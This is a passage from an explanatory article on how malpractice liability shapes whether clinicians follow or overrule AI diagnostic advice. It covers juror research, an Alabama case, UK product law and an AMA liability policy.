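If the penalties for wrongly following and wrongly overruling the AI are equal, a clinician protects herself by following it whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty for wrongly overruling it is 1.5 times as large, the threshold falls to 40%, which gives her a legal reason to follow some advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

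The imbalance can be much greater when the AI flags a problem, because patients can sue over a missed cancer but rarely have much to sue over after an unnecessary scan. If F is 2% of O, the threshold is about 2%, so a radiologist protects herself by ordering follow-up even when she is 97% sure that the flag is false. That may also be best for the patient if the cancer is deadly and the scan is harmless. But Michael Bernstein, who led the juror research, worries about "defensive medicine", in which clinicians order extra scans and examinations that raise costs and make patients anxious.

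The legal incentives change when the AI wrongly reassures. In the calf case, the family doctor could have ordered the ultrasound at little legal risk, while dropping it exposed him to a claim if the clot harmed the patient. Fear of a lawsuit should have pushed him to overrule the false line. That incentive weakens if jurors are more lenient toward a doctor whose decision matched the AI's output, as the comparison in *NEJM AI* suggests they may be. It also works only if the doctor doubts the line.

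Courts also rarely see the cases in which a clinician was right to overrule the AI. A radiologist who dismisses 50 false alarms spares 50 patients a follow-up, and none of them has a reason to sue. If she then dismisses a real one, jurors see only that case. This is another reason an AI's error rate is relevant evidence, since jurors can use it to account for the alarms that never reached a court.

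### Few decided cases

Mock verdicts show how members of the public react to a short description, but not how courts decide real claims, in which lawyers argue both sides, experts testify and jurors deliberate. Experts told Bettelheim that there are few precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. A headline can still influence a radiologist's behaviour before any court has ruled, because her decisions depend on the risk she believes she faces.

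*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The case shows how a developer can use the clinician's final say to protect itself, though it does not mean that every doctor who follows such a tool is liable. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

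Patients in England and Wales may find it difficult to claim against a developer. According to Medical Protection, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products but does not treat standalone software as a product. Phillips notes that the position is not entirely settled and that the Law Commission plans to review it. A patient can still allege negligence, but proving what went wrong inside an AI system, and who caused it, may be much harder than pointing to the doctor who signed the note. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

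### What the medical profession wants

The AMA adopted a policy on AI liability in November 2026. The policy is a position on what the law should be and sets no standard for how physicians should check AI, but it challenges the premise that they always can. In the AMA's example, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to verify what information the software used.

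The AMA's policy calls for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product, and it wants AI companies to disclose limitations and performance data. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would also protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its recommendation.

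Protecting physicians who decline an AI's advice would reduce the legal risk of overruling it and leave them freer to use their own judgment, whereas protecting those who follow the advice would reduce the legal risk of deferring. If the law did both equally, the threshold for overruling the AI would stay the same, but physicians would have less legal reason to check its advice at all. They would still have professional and moral reasons to check, and vendors who faced more of the liability would have a stronger reason to prevent errors.

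Much would depend on what "as intended" means. If a scribe's instructions require the physician to verify every line, a physician who signs a draft without catching the false scan in it may not have used the product as intended. She could lose the protection in the cases where she needs it. Vendors would have good reason to write such instructions, just as the developer in Alabama had reason to leave the final decision to doctors.
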